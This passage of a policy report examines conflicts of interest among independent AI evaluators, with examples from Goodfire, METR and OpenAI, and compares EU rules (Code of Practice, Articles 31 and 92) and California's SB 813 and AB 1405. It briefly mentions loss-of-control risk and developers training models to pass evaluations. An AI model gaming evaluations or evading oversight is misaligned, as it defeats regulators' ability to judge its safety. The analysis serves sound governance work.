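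Goodfire's ties to OpenAI look more serious. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. At that price, an employee with 0.1 percent of Goodfire would have received about $5 million. Employees who own part of Goodfire would have a reason to keep OpenAI interested, even if they own no OpenAI shares. Neither AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment nor a recusal rule limited to shares in the assessed developer would cover this interest. Acquisition talks deserve the same treatment as job talks, because both could make the evaluator part of the company it is assessing.

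Goodfire's task is also partly to help OpenAI, by using Goodfire's own platform to debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. If Goodfire later judged whether OpenAI's models were well aligned, it would face a self-review threat. If OpenAI also pays to use the platform, the arrangement could break the letter's rule on other significant business. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but OpenAI should describe Goodfire as a supplier, not an independent assessor.

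### The dismissals at OpenAI

Within weeks of Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said close work with independent safety organisations remained central to its safety efforts. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

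Both accounts could be true. An employee might break company policy by giving an evaluator information that was useful to an investigation. Whether dismissal was fair would then depend on what they shared and whether anyone had authorised it, which outsiders do not know. The former employees have an interest in presenting themselves as whistleblowers, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting the case as ordinary misconduct.

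Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Whoever is right, an evaluator will probably hear less about what is going wrong if they can interview only approved employees and staff think they could lose their jobs for such conversations.

The open letter protects evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who talk to them. Developers could protect these employees with a written rule on what they may tell evaluators and a promise not to punish anyone who follows it in good faith. Evaluators already sign confidentiality agreements, so telling them something does not make it public. The rule could still forbid sharing passwords, customers' data and the files needed to copy a model.

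### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has placed its own inspectors inside nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Each plant usually has at least two resident inspectors, who work there full time, watch operations and check maintenance.

These inspectors are federal employees. The plant's owner pays fees that help to fund the NRC, including the inspectors' time, but cannot choose the inspectors, negotiate their pay or remove them after a critical report. The pooled funds proposed for AI would likewise combine industry money with appointments by the regulator.

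Federal rules also require a plant to give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and safety checks. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Altman promised AI evaluators similar access, but OpenAI's pilot requires them to negotiate their access and speak to approved staff.

Familiarity seriously threatens the independence of someone who spends years at the same site. The NRC has traditionally limited a resident inspector's stay at one plant to seven years. Seven years would be far too long for AI, where a model may be out of date within months, but a fixed limit would suit embedded teams if their pilots become permanent. AI evaluators often know developers' staff before they arrive. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies,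 and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ethics rules bar inspectors, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in companies on a list of nuclear businesses. Federal criminal law also bars an inspector who is negotiating for a job with a plant's owner from working on matters that affect the owner's finances. Under a similar law, the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing it would have had to stop working on the assessment.

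Even this system has failed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, which the resident inspectors had missed. The plant's owner had no control over the inspectors, but the NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection largely to save the owner money.

AI also lacks technical standards like those nuclear inspectors use to decide when a plant must shut down, and few governments employ enough specialists to station them at every developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would instead rely on private verification organisations. Under the model behind it, the government would license these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped to draft the bill, told CNBC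 that without government oversight evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to keep developers' business. Licensed evaluators would risk losing their licence if they did this, but they would still have a reason to please developers if developers could choose among them.

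## European Union requirements for external evaluators

Since 2025, the European Union has had written rules on when a developer of advanced AI models should bring in an external evaluator and how independent that evaluator should be, but it does not license evaluators. The main rules are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted for the European Commission. The rules on evaluators cover only the most advanced general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks), which EU law classes as posing "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of this part of the Code, includes a statement in which the experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

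### When the Code calls for an outside evaluator

A developer that signs the Code agrees to assess at least four risks before it releases a model: that the model might help someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable large-scale cyberattacks, manipulate large numbers of people, or escape human control. The developer must run its own tests for each risk and, with two exceptions, have qualified independent evaluators run tests too.

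A developer does not need an outside evaluator for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would raise it. This is sensible for small updates. But a model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the comparison even if no outside evaluator tested it, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This gap in the rule probably matters little for the leading models, because models have improved so much since then.

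The other exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, though the Code does not specify by how much. Because the Code sets no minimum fee, a developer could abuse this exception by offering too little to attract qualified applicants.

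A rough calculation suggests that developers should seldom need it. According to the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a team working 240 days a year could do about 12. If 15 developers each released one new model a year and needed an evaluation for each of the four risks, they would need 60 evaluations, which would take five teams. If each released four models a year, they would need 20 teams. That is a lot for a field of a few hundred people, but not obviously impossible. Shortages are more likely in specialised subjects such as biological weapons.

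Twenty days is far more than the four that SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model. Under the Code, evaluators should also receive enough computing power and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test.

### How the Code defines independence

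To be qualified, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets it sees. To be independent, it must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its subsidiaries and associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with contract terms and a suitable conflict-of-interest policy to protect that freedom.

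The Code's rule on dependence is stricter than AEF-1's ban on control, because an evaluator can depend on a developer that does not control it. But "dependence" is vague. A fee for one evaluation can hardly count as dependence, since the Code expects developers to appoint their own evaluators. An evaluator that earns 60 percent of its income from one developer surely is dependent. The Code sets no threshold between these cases comparable to the 15 percent threshold for accountants.

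"Operational dependence" is even harder to interpret. If it included needing a developer's permission to test unreleased models, almost no evaluator would qualify, but if it didn't, the definition would not cover evaluators' reliance on developers for access.

The definition also covers only ties to the developer being assessed, so it does not exclude an evaluator that belongs to a rival developer. AEF-1's ban on control has the same gap. For personal conflicts, such as shares, past jobs and negotiations over future jobs, the Code relies on the evaluator's own policy and sets no look-back or cooling-off period.

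The developer chooses the evaluator and must explain the choice to the Commission's AI Office in a report that it submits when it releases the model. The safety chapter requires the developer to base this explanation on the evaluator's qualifications and does not mention independence. The Office could fill this gap by asking for the evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy and the share of its income that comes from the developer.

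The developer must also give the Office any available reports from the evaluators it used, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. This would make it harder for a developer to commission several evaluations and submit only the most favourable. The public may see much less, because developers need only publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Evaluators have more protection after a model's release. Developers must then give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model and publish the criteria for selecting them, unless the model qualifies for the "similarly safe" exception. Developers may not take legal or technical action against evaluators for testing the model or publishing findings, provided the evaluators follow basic rules on matters such as user data and public safety. Developers normally may not delay publication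 by more than 30 business days.

These promises directly address intimidation. Cutting off an evaluator's account after a critical paper would presumably count as technical retaliation, though choosing someone else for the next evaluation probably would not. The rules for testing before release include no similar promise, even though an unfavourable finding could harm the developer most at that stage.

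### What the AI Office can enforce

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warns in *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that these alternatives may take more time and effort. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, but the detailed rules on outside evaluators are in the Code. A developer that has not signed, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, could therefore argue that its internal tests are good enough, though it would have to persuade the AI Office.

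The Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled, and the Commission can fine the developer. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. One set covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations, and went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The Commission has not named them. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

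All these powers apply to developers, so an evaluator that concealed a conflict would not face a fine under them. In contrast, the US audit regulator can discipline an audit firm directly. The Office's main remedy would be to give the evaluation less weight and press the developer to find another evaluator.

Enforcement also depends on enough skilled staff. The experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and change how it recruits. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for contractors to help the Office assess models' risks, and METR now advises the Office on the risk of losing control of AI. A contractor could find itself helping the Office assess a developer that is also its client. The Office could prevent this by barring contractors from helping to assess any developer that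 has recently paid them.

### The proposal to score evaluators

The AI Office is developing a scoring system to make "independent" and "qualified" more precise. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on July 15, 2026, and on October 21 it published a report on the discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says the Office wants to score evaluators on both qualification and independence. An independent evaluator should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. "Influence" is broader than the Code's "dependence", since a developer may influence an evaluator that could easily survive without it.

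Participants were generally positive but had some questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office responded at the workshop and in writing, and describes its answers as current views that may change.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) offered places to people with experience evaluating advanced models or a strong record in AI governance. Some participants therefore probably work for organisations that the Office would score. The AI Evaluator Forum had a similar conflict when its members wrote AEF-1, but in this case a public body makes the final decision.

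The criteria will have to cover the different ties that existing evaluators have to developers. To assess financial independence, the Office will need a way to compare Apollo's fees from developers, METR's free tokens, and Transluce's donations from developers' employees. Management independence could depend on whether an investor such as Anthropic has a say in how Goodfire operates. Operational independence is weaker when a developer supplies the evaluator's equipment and approves its staff, as OpenAI does for Transluce.

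An evaluator would also need a separate independence score for each developer. Money from Anthropic's employees is a much stronger reason to worry about Transluce's reports on Anthropic than about its reports on Google.

How the Office combines the scores could matter as much as the criteria. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical host from earlier, applied to test a Corvane model and received the following invented scores out of 5.

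| Criterion | Larkfield's score |
|---|---|
| Qualification | 5 |
| Management independence | 5 |
| Operational independence | 3 |
| Financial independence | 1 |
| Average | 3.5 |

If the pass mark were an average of 3, Larkfield would pass despite relying on Corvane's computing credits. If Larkfield also needed at least 2 on every criterion, it would fail until it found another source of computing power. A minimum for each criterion seems much safer. If only the average counted, an evaluator could make up for a serious conflict of interest by hiring better engineers, which would not make its reports any less biased.

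### Notified bodies

The AI Act has stricter conflict-of-interest rules for notified bodies, the EU's government-approved private certifiers. They certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain facial recognition systems. These are finished systems for a particular use, unlike the general-purpose models that the Code covers.

Under Article 31 of the Act, a notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the company's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not offer consultancy that could compromise their judgment. The body may still use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations.

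The EU requirement is close to what US law requires of financial auditors. It would probably disqualify METR, Apollo and Goodfire, because all three have helped developers with their safety work. If Anthropic still has a stake in Goodfire, that would be a further problem for Goodfire's work at OpenAI.

The rules still let companies choose and pay the notified body that certifies them, which is a conflict of interest. Separating roles also does not help an assessor who sees only what the company prepares. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. An AI developer could also hide evidence if it chose which samples to show an evaluator.

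### Experts whom the Commission appoints

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can pick experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the AI Act's scientific panel.

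This arrangement largely removes the developer's leverage over the expert who evaluates its model. The Commission chooses the expert and can require the developer to give them as much access as its own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the expert tests. An expert who writes a critical report does not need the developer's goodwill to get access again.

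Such experts may become dependent on the Commission instead. The regulation partly reflects this risk by requiring the Commission to take into account any earlier evaluations an expert has done for it, but it does not specify whether that experience should count for or against the expert.

The Commission must also consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with one. It must look back at least 12 months for contracts. The Code's definition does not cover an evaluator's ties to a rival, but these rules would, because they apply to ties with any AI company. Each expert must make a declaration of interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

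Developers can object to an expert, but an objection is grounds for dismissing the expert only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. This standard makes it difficult for a developer to remove a known critic.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Risto Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute criticised an earlier draft as weaker than the rules at other EU agencies. Uuk pointed out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for a drug company in the past three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare interests from the past five years. Both agencies publish the declarations. Uuk also objected that the draft did not require a declaration, and that it focused on contracts and left out research grants, access to computing power and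 seats on advisory boards.

The final regulation requires the declaration, which resolves one of these objections. Most ties still do not automatically disqualify an expert, because the Commission only has to take them into account. The Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt, but Uuk wanted dismissal to be mandatory.

Uuk also proposed banning evaluators from joining a developer for 12 months after an evaluation, but the regulation's article on experts contains no such ban. The regulation is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts whom a developer facing a fine may hire to read the Commission's confidential file. Any of them who then takes a job with that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission. That rule protects trade secrets, but the Commission could easily require the same notice from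 its own evaluators.

Uuk wanted looser rules in one respect. Until August 2028, people could move directly from a developer into evaluation work with no restriction based on past ties. After that, a conflict with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude them, and the Commission would consider older ties only if they were to the developer under evaluation. Attracting scarce experts from industry is a reasonable aim, but someone who left OpenAI last month should not assess a model they helped to train. Banning people only from evaluating their own former projects would prevent the worst self-review and exclude few people.

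The table below applies the three sets of rules to Larkfield's ties to Corvane. It includes Article 31 to show how much stricter those requirements are, although Article 31 would not apply to an evaluation of a general-purpose model.

| Larkfield's tie | Code of Practice | Article 31 | Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free computing credits from Corvane | A problem only if Larkfield depends on them | Probably not allowed | The Commission would consider them |
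| Free advice on Corvane's safeguards | No specific rule | Not allowed | The Commission would consider any contract from the past year |
| A researcher's shares in Corvane | Depends on Larkfield's own policy | Larkfield would probably have to take her off the work | She would have to declare them if she were an appointed expert |

### Three types of inspection body

A regulator can classify evaluators by their degree of independence, rather than only as independent or not. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organisations that inspect products, equipment and other items, defines three types of inspection body with different degrees of independence.

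| Type | Relationship to the items it inspects | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | Independent of everyone involved, with no part in designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining the items | An evaluator that neither builds models nor works for companies that do |
| B | A separate unit of an organisation that does these things, which inspects only for that organisation | A developer's internal testing team, if it has its own management |
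| C | Part of an organisation that does these things, but may also inspect for outsiders | A firm that sells safety tools and also evaluates models |

A Type C body must have safeguards that separate its inspections from its other work, and the same person normally may not both design and inspect an item. National accreditation bodies check whether inspection bodies meet the standard, but AEF-1 has no equivalent check.

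An AI version would help readers see differences that a single label hides. Among OpenAI's embedded assessors, for example, Goodfire would be closer to Type C than Type A because of its work on debugging. The AI Office could require a Type A evaluator for tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release, and accept Type C for work that mainly helps the developer improve its safeguards. Developers could still use evaluators with useful commercial experience, and readers would be less likely to mistake them for fully independent ones.

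The definition of Type A would need some changes for AI. METR might not qualify because it uses AI models in its own research and engineering and also tests models from the same companies. The exception in Article 31 for systems that an assessor needs for its own operations would solve this. The definition would also need to make clear whether a developer's safety policy counts as an inspected item. If it does, METR's advice on such policies would be a bigger obstacle than its use of the models.

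The types also do not reflect how much of an evaluator's income comes from one client. Under the standard, financial pressure must not compromise an inspection, and the body must continually check for risks to its impartiality, but there is no equivalent of the accountants' 15 percent threshold. An evaluator could qualify as Type A and still earn most of its fees from one developer. The AI Office's proposed financial criterion could therefore complement the types.

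A related standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, applies to organisations that certify how companies manage matters such as quality or security. Under this standard, a recognised safeguard is for staff who have advised a client to wait at least two years before helping to audit that client. The same gap would be hard to impose in AI, where two years covers several generations of models, but it is a useful comparison for the 12 months in the Article 92 rules.

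### The Office's questions about embedded evaluators

On November 27, 2026, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluation, planned for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. OpenAI's six-week pilot with Transluce would probably not meet this definition.

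The Office wants suggestions on how long embedded evaluators should stay, how to settle disputes about the scope of their work, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report. It also raises the possibility that evaluators should publish which access requests the developer refused, as Transluce plans to do. Shared answers to these questions would strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations, because a developer that offered worse terms would have to explain why.

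Another question is whether embedded evaluators should have public tiers of qualification, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should assign them. Much of an embedded evaluator's past work is confidential, so the Office would struggle to judge its quality. If the Office relied on references from developers, evaluators would need to please them to reach a higher tier. The Office could instead read the unredacted reports itself, using its power to demand information from developers to get them.

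The Office also mentions cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators as possible safeguards. Rotation would be harder to arrange in AI evaluation than in financial auditing. An evaluator who had spent months inside OpenAI would know a lot about its unreleased models, and OpenAI would not want that person to move straight to Anthropic. A gap between the two placements would reduce the risk to trade secrets but keep a scarce specialist away from other developers.

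## California's 2026 laws on AI verifiers and auditors

The EU's enforcement powers apply to developers, but California has begun to regulate evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" (called verifiers here) that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars them from certain ties to the companies they audit. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

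State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, the verification law, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, according to the legislative record and CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Jefferson Public Radio credits Bauer-Kahan with both laws, though the same article names McNerney as the author of the verification law. The confusion may come from the August 30 vote, when the Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 to 6. LegiScan's *CA SB813* lists Bauer-Kahan beside McNerney for that vote, probably because she presented the bill in the Assembly, where he is not a member.

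In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required outside audits. Its successor, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it relies mainly on transparency. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, warned that without strong third-party verification the state might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

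A September 18 executive order brought forward some of the new laws' deadlines (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*).

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Verifiers that apply for designation | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, from January 1, 2029 |
| Agency's deadline in the law | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
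| Deadline in the executive order | May 1, 2027, for the criteria | December 1, 2027, for key work on the registry |
| Strongest sanction | Loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

### Designated verifiers

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, and Senator McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must explain its qualifications and methods, and the agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. A developer may pay a verifier at "reasonable market rates", but the payment may not depend on the results. Apollo's published policy on fees would meet both conditions.

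SB 813's wording on independence closely resembles that of the EU's Code of Practice, but it mentions only operational and management dependence on the developer, while the Code also rules out financial dependence. A verifier that earned 60 percent of its income from one developer would therefore not clearly fail this criterion. The agency must separately consider whether the verifier ensures that financial relationships do not affect its judgment, but outsiders can rarely establish that. A limit on income from one client would be easier to check, and the agency could still add one when it writes the detailed criteria.

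Each year, a verifier must tell the agency and the legislature about any changes to its funding that are relevant to its independence. Because this duty covers only changes, a verifier that had always depended on one developer might have nothing to report. The agency could address this by asking every applicant for its main sources of income and publishing the answers.

The agency's procedures for suspending verifiers must cover conflicts of interest that impair independence and false statements in applications or audit reports. Losing the designation would hurt a verifier's reputation, but SB 813 sets no fines, and developers could still legally hire evaluators without it.

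Developers will also help shape the rules, because the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know a lot about testing, but their employers would benefit from lenient criteria. The agency could let them advise without voting, as the heart-disease panels do with members who have a conflict of interest.

### Registered auditors

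AB 1405 has stricter conflict-of-interest rules. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they apply to "covered" audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. That probably includes an audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework but probably not a benchmark score, so hosts such as Epoch AI and MLCommons could continue without registering.

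A registered auditor faces four main restrictions:

- It may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie by itself.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including any system or process that it materially designed, developed or operated for the company.
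- Nobody working on the audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job with a material role in the subject of the audit.

These rules would cover several of the ties described in earlier sections. Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, which looks like a prohibited business relationship. The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the project. But METR was estimating how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, which may not have been a covered audit. The law could also exclude the most consequential evaluations of a model's abilities for the same reason.

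The general restriction has no thresholds, so auditors must decide how many shares are too many, whether a spouse's job counts and whether an investment from a rival developer matters. The agency could answer these questions without a new law, because it may adopt further professional standards. It should also decide how to treat free computing credits. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of tokens that OpenAI paid for. Credits used in the audit itself are more like an expense than a reward, but credits for the auditor's other research are closer to a gift, and the agency should probably count them as a financial tie.

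AB 1405 may itself create a conflict of interest by requiring auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably fix each fault they find. If the company adopts those measures, the same auditor may have to judge a year later whether they work. The ban on auditors reviewing their own work might not apply, since suggesting a measure is not clearly the same as materially designing it. The agency could allow the suggestions but require a different auditor to assess any fix based on them.

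The public will learn little about auditors' conflicts of interest from the registry. Auditors must provide their contact details, certifications, standards and a description of their services, but need not name their owners, clients or donors. The law does not list conflicts among the required contents of an audit report, and the report goes to the audited company rather than to the public. The auditor must sign a statement that it followed the law. It must also describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it had, so a developer could not quietly restrict an audit and then present it as complete.

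Enforcement depends mainly on complaints. Anyone may report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not punish employees who do so. The agency may then investigate, but the law does not provide for routine inspections like those US financial auditors undergo. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 sets no fines, so the Attorney General would have to rely on another law to seek one.

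Licensed accountants are exempt from the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The agency must refer any violation it finds to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate rules because accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest, but two regulators could treat the same conflict differently.

The agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the registry scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $50,000 a year. Large accounting firms could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might not. The legislature can lower the fees by paying part of the cost from general taxes.

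### What lawmakers removed

Under the original SB 813, private bodies would have certified AI models, and certification could have protected developers in lawsuits over harm, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A developer that feared a $1 billion claim could therefore have paid a lenient certifier many times the normal price of an audit and still saved money.

The enacted law contains no such protection. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can still use an audit to argue that it was careful, so it has some reason to prefer an easy one. But the benefit is much smaller and less certain than that protection would have been.

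Lawmakers also abandoned a plan for common standards. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. According to a later analysis from the California State Assembly, the commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". Under the enacted law, verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers existing standards when designating them. Developers may therefore be able to choose between strict and lenient methods as well as between strict and lenient verifiers.

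In April 2025, AB 1405 applied only to audits that a state statute required, according to LegiPlex. The final version also covers voluntary audits of compliance with state law and includes the general ban on conflicting interests. But it dropped a rule in earlier versions that barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Under the enacted law, auditors can open job talks as soon as the work ends, so the hope of a job could still lead them to soften their findings. A ban of three or six months would have hindered recruitment less than the 12-month ban, and might have been a better compromise than having none.

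### Can a market of verifiers police itself?

Fathom, the nonprofit that helped draft the federal FRONTIER Act, also sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Fathom favours a market in which governments license private verifiers that compete for developers' business. Private organisations can pay specialists more than governments usually do and update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law.

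Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* acknowledges that AI assurance does not yet have independence rules equivalent to those in financial auditing, and that many evaluators do business with companies they might assess. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always suspect bias in "a pay-for-play business". He proposes that accreditors check the assessors. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first, since clients cannot tell which assessors are competent. Both work for firms that could gain customers from such a system, though the firms would also be subject to it.

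A licence protects independence only if the holder has more to lose than to gain from a mild report. Suppose a verifier expects its licence to bring in $5 million in profit over the next five years, and a developer hints at further work worth $500,000 in profit if the report is mild. Considering money alone, the verifier should refuse only if a mild report carries more than a 10 percent chance of losing the licence. A regulator that relies on complaints would struggle to make the risk that high, because the developer is pleased with the report and outsiders cannot see the evidence. Gujarat's pollution auditors could also lose their certification, and many still filed false readings. The market would need random re-checks of verifiers' work, which neither California law requires.

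Critics such as Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists fear a repeat of the rating shopping that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Siegel-Singh prefers pooled funding and wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their quality. SB 813 would do little to prevent such shopping. A developer could ask several verifiers how they would test its model, hire the most lenient and say nothing about the others. As a simple safeguard, the agency could require verifiers to report every assessment that a developer starts and then abandons.

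Bauer-Kahan is concerned that evaluators hold back criticism so that developers will invite them again, and some first-hand evidence supports this. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR takes no fees from those companies, so the pressure must come largely from its need for access. Neither law gives an evaluator a right to return. A licence might make the problem worse if a verifier had to keep winning assessments to justify the licence's cost.

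Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, however, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. His concern is plausible, but it seems a weak reason to keep testing voluntary, because a developer with something to hide can decline a voluntary test, while a compulsory one produces at least some evidence. How much evidence depends on the legal minimum, so lawmakers should specify access and testing time as well as requiring a report.

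### The governor's expert group

Newsom's executive order also convened experts to propose stronger laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026) reports that one question was whether frontier developers should have to embed a designated verifier in their labs. The group included Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; Stanford professor Rob Reich; Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer; and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. Hadfield has long advocated licensed private regulators for AI, so she brought useful expertise but also an existing view on a verifier market.

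The governor published the recommendations on November 18. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would replace the voluntary scheme with compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state would set baseline standards and license verifiers, and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the group also wants the state to consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting developers hire their own auditors.

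Having the state assign evaluators to companies would be the most important change for conflicts of interest, because it would largely stop companies from shopping for evaluators and give evaluators much less reason to please the companies they test. However, assignment is only something to "consider", and verifier firms that expect to compete for clients may oppose it. The state would also need either staff who could match evaluators to tests or a lottery among qualified evaluators.

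Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that evaluators would get full access to the people and information they need, and that the state would see their findings without redactions. Developers would have to prove that they comply. If they could not, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of further model development. These terms would reduce evaluators' dependence on developers for access far more than the 2026 laws do. A developer that withheld evidence would weaken its own case, and an evaluator could report a problem to the state even if the developer kept it out of the public version.

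Another proposal would help fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. At a hypothetical rate of 5 percent, the surcharge would raise $10 million a year from the $200 million that Anthropic expects to spend annually on Accenture's work, if it applied to that work. Evaluators could use CalCompute for some of their own research and rely less on developers' computing credits, but they would still need developers' cooperation to run unreleased models.

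Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the attention to independent evaluation. Before joining Anthropic, he helped write *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how California should implement SB 53. The report discloses his move and an adviser's move to OpenAI. Neither California law covers people who advise on the rules for evaluators, though they change jobs as often as evaluators do.

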